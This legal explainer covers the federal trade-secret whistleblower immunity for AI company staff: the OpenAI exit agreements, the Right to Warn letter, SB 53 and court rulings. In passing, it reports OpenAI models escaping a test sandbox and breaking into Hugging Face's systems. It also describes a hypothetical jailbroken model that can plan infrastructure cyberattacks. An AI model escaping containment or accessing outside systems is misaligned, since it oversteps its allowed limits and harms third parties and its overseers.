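# The Defend Trade Secrets Act's whistleblower immunity and employees of AI companies

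## Trade secrets, confidentiality contracts and the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a United States federal law enacted in May 2016, lets companies sue in federal court when someone takes or discloses their trade secrets. Its whistleblower exception, section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the United States Code, gives people immunity from liability under trade secret law when they confidentially share a secret with an attorney or a government official and their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception applies in every industry and does not mention artificial intelligence. It matters to employees of AI companies because they often learn of a model's dangers before outsiders do, and most of what they know about the model is confidential.

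### What counts as a trade secret at an AI company

Federal law defines trade secrets broadly. Section 1839(3) of the U.S. Code (2021) covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", in any medium, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, adds that information an employee has merely memorized can also qualify. An employee who describes a training run from memory, without copying any files, may therefore still be disclosing a trade secret.

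Much of what an AI company produces fits this definition. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. A rival who obtained them could run the model without paying to train it, so companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights on restricted servers. Training methods have similar value. In testimony to a House subcommittee, *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, the law and engineering professor Villasenor (2025) listed as potential trade secrets an AI system's algorithm, its source code, how its developers select and use training data, and what they learn from testing about improving its performance. Even companies that publish a model's weights tend to withhold the data, code and methods behind them. Villasenor also argued that a company can own a trade secret that nobody there understands, such as an algorithm that a system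 developed by adapting itself.

Unpublished safety test results are a harder case. Suppose a test shows a model giving useful help with a cyberattack. A competitor could profit from knowing which safeguards failed, what the testers tried, and what the model can do that other models cannot. Keeping secret the bare fact that the model failed may be worth a good deal to the company, but mainly because publication would embarrass it. The statute requires that *another* person be able to obtain economic value from the information, so a court might well decide that the bare fact is not a trade secret. But the employee has to judge this before any court does, and a report containing only the bare fact would give an official little to check.

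*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) gives an example in which reporting a safety risk could mean disclosing trade secrets. A company trains a leading model, and a routine internal evaluation finds that, with some jailbreaking (prompting designed to get around a model's safeguards), the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to circumvent, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee who wanted a government agency to take this seriously would need to hand over the results, and probably to explain how the testers got around the safeguards and why the new ones are weak. Some of that information is plausibly a trade secret. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether the company has broken any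 law.

### What an employee who speaks up can face

The company in that example could respond with a trade secret claim. The federal chapter on trade secrets, which the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO) publishes in full, allows both prosecution and private lawsuits. Theft of a trade secret under section 1832 carries up to ten years in prison, but a prosecutor must show that the person intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A person who gives test results to a safety regulator does not closely fit that description. A civil claim under section 1836 does not require intent to benefit anyone economically, so it is the more realistic threat. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can order the seizure of property containing the secret before hearing from the person who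 has it. State law also protects trade secrets, and according to Villasenor, every state except New York and North Carolina has enacted some version of a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act.

Breach of contract is a separate claim. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee to share the employer's confidential information, which the contract can define to include much more than trade secrets. An employer suing under an NDA has to prove only that the contract covered the information and the employee shared it, not that the information had economic value to a rival. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), explains that American law usually lets competent adults sign away whatever rights they choose,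 unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Courts have sometimes refused to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers on that ground. But employees cannot count on this, and the prospect of a lawsuit can keep them quiet even if the company would eventually lose.

A company can retaliate without suing, by dismissing the employee or withholding shares or other compensation. The employee then has to find a legal ground for going to court. By default, as LawAI points out, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from such retaliation, although Congress has passed protections for particular industries such as railroads and food processing. California, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, has a strong general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, which protects workers who report a violation of a law or regulation to the government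 or inside the company.

By its terms, the DTSA immunity covers civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law. The best-known dispute over silence at an AI company was instead about contracts and equity.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave departing staff papers with nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. The terms barred them from ever criticizing the company or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which is compensation they had already earned. Piper put its value at likely millions of dollars.

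Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, declined to sign. Quartz reported that he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better).

OpenAI retreated within a week. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that he had not known about the provision. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the post. Piper's follow-up reporting casts doubt on his last statement, because it showed Altman's signature on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity. On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, and it released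 most of them from their non-disparagement terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

If Altman's account is right, OpenAI never used the clause. It may still have had an effect, since people who feared losing millions had reason to stay quiet whether or not the company meant to act. OpenAI's retreat did not change the law that had let it propose such terms, as Bullock and Arnold note, and other companies remained free to write similar ones. In November 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London laboratory were objecting to a non-disparagement clause in their own contracts. One of them, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, thought the purpose was "to basically intimidate people", whether or not the clause was enforceable. Google replied, according to Radar Digital's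 *Google DeepMind* (2026), that former employees are not held to the clause and that new recruits now get different contracts. The researchers want the old contracts changed as well.

OpenAI's NDAs also led one or more anonymous whistleblowers to complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, in June 2024 and to write to its chair on July 1. According to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*, they alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward for reporting. It was not clear whether those agreements were still in force. On August 1, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Altman about the complaint. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many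 employee requests to disclose information to federal authorities it had received since 2023, and whether it had allowed those disclosures.

The whistleblowers took a dispute about AI safety to a securities regulator because the SEC has a rule against NDAs that make no exception for reporting securities violations to it, and no comparable rule existed for reports about dangerous AI models. Their lawyer said that the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish in July 2024 whether the agency had opened an investigation.

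### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, between OpenAI's retreat and the July letter to the SEC, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. The four who then worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only named signatory then employed at either company. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

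The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are. The companies had only weak obligations to share this with governments, they wrote, and none to share it with anyone else. That left employees among the few people able to hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

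1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will help set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, and will let current and former employees raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with those bodies.
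4. It will not retaliate against current and former employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The "Right to Warn" letter asked companies for voluntary promises and did not propose a statute. Its first principle seems to be a direct response to OpenAI's exit agreements of the month before.

The "Right to Warn" letter also includes limits on disclosure. The freedom in the third principle holds only "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". Under the fourth, employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process exists, should use it first. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public. However, the fourth principle does not repeat the proviso about trade secrets, and a trade secret is one kind of confidential information.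 The letter therefore leaves unsettled whether an employee whose warnings have had no effect may publish a trade secret to make the danger clear.

There are good reasons for some limit of this kind. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, LawAI argues, a company could acquire a rival's weights and algorithms simply by hiring someone with access to them. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help other people reproduce it. Neither is a strong objection to protecting a confidential report to an official. Villasenor warns that government databases of AI companies' secrets would attract state-sponsored hackers, but his warning concerns rules requiring companies to report on a large scale. A single employee's report would put far less information in one place.

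The signatories' main legal claim was that ordinary whistleblower protections fall short "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were "not yet regulated". This was a fair general description of the law in 2024, with some exceptions. Federal law protects railroad workers who report hazardous safety conditions, for example, whether or not the railroad has broken a rule. But California's general whistleblower statute and the DTSA immunity both require a suspected violation. An employee in Bullock and Arnold's example would have to find a law that the company might have broken before either could apply, and this is likely to be harder the more novel the danger is. Bullock and Arnold draw a comparison with the file-sharing service Napster, which started in 1999 when its legality was uncertain, and whose successors were in litigation until 2005.

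Employees of the leading laboratories still have concerns they may want to report. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports dismissals in October 2026. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on handling sensitive information, while one of them, Mikita Balesni, said he believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests.

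## What the immunity covers, condition by condition

### Where the idea came from

Before 2016, an employee who gave an employer's trade secrets to the authorities had little settled law to rely on. The federal criminal chapter on trade secrets made an exception for reporting a suspected violation to a government body with lawful authority over it, but the exception did not protect against lawsuits under state law. Courts also recognized a limited privilege to disclose secrets for reasons of public policy, but it depended on the circumstances of each case, and some courts required whistleblowers to show that they had handed over only relevant material.

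Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, proposed a more predictable exception in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017). He argued that the routine NDAs companies need to protect their secrets also deter the people best placed to reveal illegal activity. His solution was to let people disclose a secret only to a "trusted intermediary", meaning a government official or an attorney. Both have legal duties to keep such information confidential, so the secret would not reach competitors. Congressional staff working on the DTSA saw an early draft, and Menell writes that section 7 of the Act implements his proposals.

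Senators Patrick Leahy and Charles Grassley sponsored the provision as an amendment, which won unanimous support in the Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2016. Grassley said that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft" when they expose misconduct responsibly. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act*, Menell explains that Congress chose an immunity rather than just a defense because the cost of fighting a lawsuit, even successfully, would discourage people from so much as consulting a lawyer.

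OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the laws could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. Menell had earlier tried to answer the same objection.

### The conditions in the text

Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code protects "an individual", which includes current and former employees, contractors, consultants and people who never worked for the company. The term does not seem to include organizations. If a testing firm reported a client, the staff member who made the report could claim the immunity, but the firm probably could not.

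The immunity covers disclosing the secret. Trade secret law also restricts how people obtain secrets, and the criminal provision on theft lists copying and downloading separately from communicating. An employee who describes a test result to an official from memory has only disclosed it, but if the employee first copies the evaluation logs to a personal drive, the immunity does not clearly cover the copying. Another clause leaves people liable for acts that other laws prohibit, "such as the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means".

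Freedom to Tinker's *The Defend Trade Secrets Act and Whistleblowers*, a critique written shortly before the Act passed, warned that this clause could cancel the immunity entirely. A company might restrict access by contract and then treat a whistleblower's access as unlawful, or it might invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Supreme Court reduced the second risk in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that people do not violate the anti-hacking law by opening files they are entitled to open, even for a forbidden reason. The risk from contractual restrictions remains. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) lists as misconduct "taking OpenAI's documents outside of our IT system, unless protected by law".

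An employee is therefore safer telling an official which documents exist than carrying them out of the building. The official may then be able to subpoena them. California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

The immunity covers disclosures to attorneys and to federal, state and local government officials. Congress dropped the old requirement that the government body have authority over the violation, so an employee can report a suspected breach of California law to a federal agency that has no power to enforce it. The report may reach an official "directly or indirectly". The statute does not define "indirectly", but the obvious case is a lawyer who passes the report on. The attorney does not have to be the employee's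 own. The main rule refers to "an attorney", while a later paragraph on retaliation lawsuits refers to "the attorney of the individual", which suggests that a lawyer at a whistleblower charity would qualify before the employee had hired anyone.

The employee must make the disclosure "in confidence", for example in a private letter to an investigator rather than in testimony at an open hearing. The statute doesn't govern what the official does with the information afterwards, so the employee depends on other law to protect it. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, exempts reports by the safety staff it covers from the state's public records act. The attorney general may pass those reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

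The disclosure must also be "solely" for the purpose of reporting or investigating the suspected violation. An employee who is angry with the company can presumably still qualify, since anger is a motive and not a purpose of the disclosure. Using the secret to bargain for severance pay or to persuade a legislator that the law ought to change would be a second purpose, and a court that took "solely" literally could refuse the immunity. Hoping for a reward probably does not disqualify an employee, since Menell's account of the immunity treats federal programs that pay whistleblowers as examples of the reporting Congress wanted to encourage.

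The "suspected violation of law" can be of any law, whether federal, state or local, civil or criminal. The employee only has to suspect a violation, so a report that turns out to be mistaken can still qualify. The text does not require the suspicion to be reasonable, although a court might well read in that requirement. But there must be a law that the employee suspects someone of breaking. If no law forbids the release of a dangerous model, the immunity does not cover a disclosure that reports only the danger.

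A person may also include a trade secret in a complaint or other document filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding, and the statute does not repeat the condition about purpose for these filings. A person who sues an employer for retaliation over reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to his or her attorney and use it in the case, if the person files every document containing it under seal and does not otherwise disclose it without a court order. This provision helps someone who already has a retaliation claim under another law, but it does not create a new claim.

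### The notice in employment contracts

Congress also adopted Menell's recommendation that NDAs tell employees about the exception. Employers must give notice of the immunity in any employee contract made or updated after May 11, 2016 that governs the use of trade secrets or other confidential information. "Employee" here includes contractors and consultants. The contract can instead refer to a policy document that sets out how to report suspected violations.

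The penalty for leaving the notice out is mild. An employer that sues an employee who did not receive the notice cannot recover attorney fees or exemplary damages under the DTSA. (Exemplary damages are an extra award, of up to twice the ordinary damages, for willful and malicious misappropriation.) The employer can still sue for its actual losses and for an injunction. The statute provides no fine and gives employees no claim over a missing notice. The penalty matters only when the immunity fails, because an immune employee owes no damages for the disclosure.

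This rule came up in the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's NDAs. Whistleblower Network News reported that a fact sheet from the whistleblowers' law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, listed section 1833(b)(1)–(3) among the provisions the agreements potentially violated. Only paragraph (3), the notice rule, places a duty on employers, so the alleged violation of this statute was presumably a missing notice.

OpenAI's published policies do not contain the notice. The January 2026 version says staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" without informing the company first. It names Congress and several federal agencies, and directs staff to the California attorney general's hotline for breaches of SB 53 or potentially catastrophic safety issues. It does not mention the trade secret immunity, or that staff may show confidential material to their own lawyer. In the accompanying announcement,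 OpenAI (2026) wrote that revealing trade secrets remains prohibited, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures", but did not explain what that right includes. The earlier policy from OpenAI (2024) also omitted the notice, though it said the company did not prohibit anyone from providing documents to agencies that enforce the law.

OpenAI may still be complying with the rule. Its employment contracts may contain the notice, or they may refer to the Raising Concerns Policy. Such a reference is arguably enough, since the statute requires the policy document to set out a reporting policy but does not expressly require it to describe the immunity. But an employee who read only the policy would not learn that federal law protects a confidential conversation with a lawyer.

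In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on reporting suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing severe risks. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the advocacy group AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes this as only part of the company's whistleblowing policy. Because the published document covers only one kind of report, it cannot show whether Anthropic's contracts include the immunity notice. Internal policies are also weaker protection than the immunity, which binds a company whatever its policy contains. AIWI points out that such policies do not create enforceable rights unless they explicitly provide for them.

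### How AI laws widen the immunity

The immunity covers more disclosures whenever a legislature makes something new illegal. SB 53, whose main duties took effect in January 2026, began to regulate some of the risks that the "Right to Warn" signatories had called unregulated.

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach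 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A company that breaks a published safety promise may now be breaking the law, though the same conduct might not have been illegal in 2024. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, so sometimes only employees can check whether a company is keeping its promise. They can report what they find to an official, including the redacted material, without liability under trade secret law.

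In February 2026, OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disputed what such promises required. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first with "high" cybersecurity capability, although it wrote that it had no definitive evidence the model reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's framework ruled out releasing a "high" risk model without first putting safeguards in place. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by omitting the required safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that these applied only to models that could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded the framework's wording was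 "ambiguous".

The Midas Project had to work from public documents. An employee with the same suspicion could have given the internal test results to the attorney general, and the immunity would not have depended on whether OpenAI's reading was correct.

SB 53 still leaves out a good deal. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state, because the law's reporting duty is mostly limited to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. If OpenAI had kept quiet, an employee could not have relied on that duty and would have needed to suspect some other violation, perhaps of computer crime law,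 which is hard to apply to a break-in that no person intended.

The immunity also covers disclosures made to investigate a suspected violation, so the position changed once California opened a formal investigation into the incident. In August OpenAI called for amendments that would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. If California adopts them, employees could also report a failure to monitor as a violation.

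### A worked example

Suppose a large frontier developer's tests show that a new model gives strong help with cyberattacks, and the company releases it with safeguards that its own staff find easy to defeat. An employee wants to pass on the test results, which contain trade secrets. The table assumes that the employee obtained the results lawfully and shares them in confidence, solely to report or investigate a violation, where there is one to report.

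| Recipient | The company misstated the results | It said nothing false, but seems to have broken its published framework | It said nothing false, and the employee suspects no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Member of Congress | Probably applies, but untested | Probably applies, but untested | Does not apply |
| Employee's lawyer | Applies | Applies | Untested if the employee is asking whether a law was broken |
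| Journalist | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Outside evaluator | Does not apply, except perhaps as a route to an official (untested) | Does not apply, with the same possible exception | Does not apply |
| Foreign regulator | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

If the company misstated the results, SB 53 is the obvious law to cite, but its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk may not cover statements about how much a model helps human hackers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A false statement about helping hackers could still be a false statement about compliance with the framework, or a deceptive practice under federal consumer protection law. The employee does not have to determine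 which law applies before going to an agency, because a suspicion is enough.

The immunity does not extend to what is in the right-hand column, and a company has some control over whether its conduct falls there. SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks and change them, provided they publish any material change with a justification within 30 days. In Nolan's article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project described the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that promised little and kept its promise would not have violated SB 53, however weak its safeguards. A smaller developer would not need a framework at all.

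The employee's lawyer is the best first recipient whatever the facts. Few engineers can tell whether weak safeguards breach a framework, and finding out can naturally be read as "investigating". Immunity is less certain for an employee who has no violation in mind and asks only whether there might be one, because a court could hold that nothing was yet "suspected". That reading would be harsh, given that Menell and the sponsors wanted people to be able to seek legal advice.

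A member of Congress is a federal official in the ordinary sense of the words, and the statute does not limit "official" to people who enforce the law. No court appears to have decided whether members of Congress qualify. The greater risk is that an employee who sends a member test results partly to argue for a stricter law may no longer be disclosing them "solely" to report a violation.

Journalists are not among the permitted recipients, even if they promise confidentiality. Neither are private evaluators, the outside organizations that test models for dangerous abilities. An employee does not need the immunity to discuss results with an evaluator that the company has already allowed to see them. Without that permission, the employee would have to argue that the evaluator was an indirect route to an official, which is plausible only if the evaluator was going to pass the report on in confidence.

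A report to a foreign regulator, such as the European Union's AI Office, could be the most dangerous. "Federal, State, or local" does not include foreign governments. Section 1831, on economic espionage, carries up to 15 years in prison for knowingly passing on a trade secret without authorization while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. It does not specify that the benefit must be economic. A prosecution over a safety report seems unlikely, but the employee would have no immunity against one. Under OpenAI's policy, staff in the European Union may report to the competent authorities there. Those employees could argue that the company had authorized the disclosure, though their protection would then come from European law and the company's policy.

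## How courts have applied the immunity

The best-known rulings on the immunity all decided motions to dismiss, which defendants file early in a lawsuit to argue that a claim fails even if every fact in the complaint is true. The judge therefore accepts the employer's allegations and generally considers only the complaint and the documents it relies on. If the judge denies the motion, the case moves on to discovery, a slow and expensive process in which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. An employee with a good immunity argument can still end up in discovery, because the employer wrote the complaint that the judge relies on.

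### *Unum Group v. Loftus*

Timothy Loftus, a director of disability insurance benefits at Unum Group, had worked for the insurer since 1985. In September 2016, Unum's in-house lawyers interviewed him for an internal investigation of its claims practices. That month, cameras recorded him leaving the office with two boxes and a briefcase, and two days later with a shopping bag full of documents, according to the law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2016). He later left with his company laptop and another full bag. He returned the laptop but kept the papers. His lawyer told Unum that Loftus had handed them over for legal advice on his own position and on whether Unum was complying with its settlement with regulators. In October, Unum sued him for trade secret misappropriation under federal and Massachusetts law, and for conversion (wrongfully taking or keeping someone else's property).

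Loftus moved to dismiss the trade secret claims. On December 6, 2016, in the first reported decision on the immunity, the federal district court in Massachusetts denied the motion. It treated the immunity as an affirmative defense, which could succeed at this stage only if the complaint and a few other permitted sources established it "with certitude". They did not, because the judge could not tell which documents Loftus had taken, whether he had given all of them to his lawyer, or whether he had other plans for them. Loftus also had not filed a whistleblower suit that might have shown what violation he suspected.

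The judge then ordered Loftus and his lawyer to surrender the documents to the court, destroy all copies, and state under oath whether anyone else had received them. Neither could give the documents to a third party without the court's permission. Menell, who criticized the decision on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, presumed that the government counted as a third party. But the order rested only on the conversion claim, which Loftus had conceded was at least arguable, so he might have lost the documents even if the judge had accepted his immunity defense.

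The court never decided whether Loftus was immune. The two sides ended the case by agreement in February 2017, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, a service that tracks court filings.

### Immunity from suit, or a defense to prove

Menell thought the *Loftus* court had turned the immunity into the kind of uncertain defense that Congress meant to replace. He compared the immunity to qualified immunity, which protects police officers and other officials from some lawsuits. In *Saucier v. Katz* (2001), the Supreme Court described qualified immunity as an "immunity from suit" rather than a "mere defense" and told judges to resolve it as early as possible. Menell argued that under the *Loftus* approach, a company can put any whistleblower through a lawsuit just by disputing the person's motives.

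He also objected to the judge's treating the lack of a whistleblower suit as a point against Loftus. Most whistleblower cases begin without the company's knowledge. The False Claims Act, for instance, lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it, but they must file under seal, and the company does not receive the complaint while the government investigates. An employee who had to point to a lawsuit to claim the immunity would reveal the investigation to the company.

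Menell would instead shift the burden to the employer once an employee swears to having met the statute's conditions. The employer would then have to produce concrete evidence that the employee shared the documents with someone else or for an improper purpose, or the trade secret claim would end. Menell also argues that Unum brought the claim in bad faith and should have paid Loftus's legal fees.

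There is still a reasonable case for the court's reading. The immunity has conditions, and whether an employee met them is a question of fact that the employee can answer and the employer usually can't. Unum knew that boxes of documents had left its building but had only a lawyer's word for where they had gone. If a lawyer's word were enough to end a lawsuit, someone leaving for a competitor could give one copy to a lawyer and keep another. The comparison with qualified immunity is also imperfect. Qualified immunity often depends on whether the law was clear at the time, which a judge can settle by reading earlier cases, whereas the DTSA immunity depends on the employee's purpose.

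These points offer some support for making the employee raise the immunity, but less for allowing full discovery before deciding whether it applies. A judge could ask both sides for sworn statements at the outset and rule on those, which would achieve most of what Menell wanted while giving the employer a chance to show that the documents went elsewhere. Foley & Lardner's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Immunization for Whistleblowers* (2018) suggests that Loftus could instead have filed an answer giving his own account and then asked for judgment on the pleadings. But a judge considering that request would still have had to resolve any factual dispute in Unum's favor.

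Later courts have mostly followed *Loftus* on this question. According to WilmerHale's *2024 Trade Secret Update* (2024), they have "regularly" held that the immunity is an affirmative defense and that the defendant must establish it. This may also make higher courts less likely to clarify the law, because a defendant who loses an early argument about an ordinary defense usually can't appeal until the case is over, and many cases settle before then. Officials who are denied qualified immunity, by contrast, can often appeal at once.

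### Employees who had already sued

Wendy Christian was the first person known to have used the immunity to defeat a claim. She had sued her former employer, Lannett, for gender and disability discrimination after it dismissed her in January 2015. She had kept company documents, and during discovery she gave her lawyers more than 22,000 pages, which they produced to Lannett. Lannett responded with a counterclaim for trade secret misappropriation.

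The DTSA does not apply to conduct that ended before May 2016, so Lannett could not rely on a disclosure that Christian allegedly made to her husband in 2013. The only later disclosure was to her own lawyers. In March 2018 the federal district court in eastern Pennsylvania held that the immunity covered it, because she made it under the court's discovery order in a lawsuit about violations of federal law. The court added that Lannett had offered no facts suggesting that Christian or her lawyers meant to show the documents to anyone except Lannett, which already owned them.

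*Christian v. Lannett* establishes little, because a company will rarely bring such a weak claim, but it does support a broad reading of "suspected violation of law". Foley & Lardner point out that the court applied the immunity to an ordinary discrimination claim that involved no fraud on the government or investors. Seyfarth Shaw's *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) argues that the decision is consistent with *Loftus*, because Christian's existing lawsuit let the judge see which violations she alleged. Loftus had said only that he was considering a lawsuit.

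An existing lawsuit did not help Christopher Young, a manager at the concrete company Argos. In 2013 he filed a sealed whistleblower suit accusing Argos of price fixing, and he shared company documents with his lawyer while preparing it. Federal and state authorities investigated but declined to take over the case, and in 2016 his lawyer moved to drop it. Argos fired Young around that time, saying it had lost confidence in his management, and he went to work for a competitor. Two years later Argos sued him and the competitor, alleging that he had secretly printed and photographed documents and recorded private conversations.

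Young argued that his earlier suit proved why he had given the documents to a lawyer. In June 2019 the federal district court in northern Georgia declined to dismiss the trade secret claim, because Argos alleged that much of what he took was unrelated to price fixing. Berman Fink Van Horn's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update* (2020) calls the ruling apparently sound, but warns that the immunity would mean little if an employer could get past it merely by alleging that *some* of the documents were irrelevant. The firm also thought that Argos's long delay in suing might point to retaliation. But Young had joined a competitor, so Argos also had a commercial reason to worry about what he still had.

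### *FirstEnergy v. Pircio*

The most detailed ruling in a whistleblower's favor is *FirstEnergy Corp. v. Pircio* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a consulting firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with federal rules on financial controls. In the summer of 2020, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House in a corruption case that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary. According to the complaint, Clearsulting fired Pircio on July 30, and he then downloaded 57 confidential FirstEnergy files, some of them unrelated to his work. He gave files to his lawyer, who passed them to the SEC, which apparently opened an investigation.

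Clearsulting demanded that Pircio delete the files. Pircio's lawyer replied that his client had shared them only with him and, through him, with government officials. The companies attached this letter to their complaint. Judge J. Philip Calabrese agreed that the immunity was an affirmative defense, but found that the companies' own documents, chiefly this letter, established it. In March 2021 he dismissed the federal and Ohio trade secret claims.

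The companies had argued that discovery might show Pircio did not act "solely" to report wrongdoing. Calabrese dismissed this as speculation. Even if Pircio's motives were mixed, the complaint did not allege that he had shown the files to anyone outside the permitted group. On this reading, "solely" mostly concerns what the employee did with the secret, which is much easier to prove than a state of mind.

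The companies also argued that the immunity covers only *disclosing* a secret, so they could still sue Pircio for how he acquired it. Acquiring a secret breaks the DTSA only if the person used "improper means", which the Act defines to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Calabrese held that exceeding one's permitted access was not on the list. Otherwise, he reasoned, a whistleblower could be immune for giving a document to the government but liable for having obtained it.

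This part of the decision is the most useful to an AI company employee who has copied evaluation results, but it is open to challenge. "Includes" usually introduces examples rather than a complete list, and another judge might well think that taking files from a former employer's system is improper. District court rulings do not bind other judges, and Calabrese found no earlier authority that directly addressed the question.

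### Contract, computer access and property claims

Pircio's victory did not end his legal troubles. The companies had brought six claims, and only two were under trade secret law.

| Claim against Pircio | Result | Could the companies try again in state court? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal trade secret law | Dismissed under the immunity | No |
| Ohio trade secret law | Dismissed under the immunity | No |
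| Breach of contract | Dismissed where it rested on the protected disclosure or on federal computer access law | Yes, for any other breach |
| Federal computer access law | Failed, because Pircio was not a hacker | No |
| Ohio law on civil liability for crimes | Failed where it rested on federal law | Yes, for the Ohio offense of unauthorized computer access |
| Declaration that the immunity did not apply | Dropped without opposition | Not a practical issue once the immunity applied |

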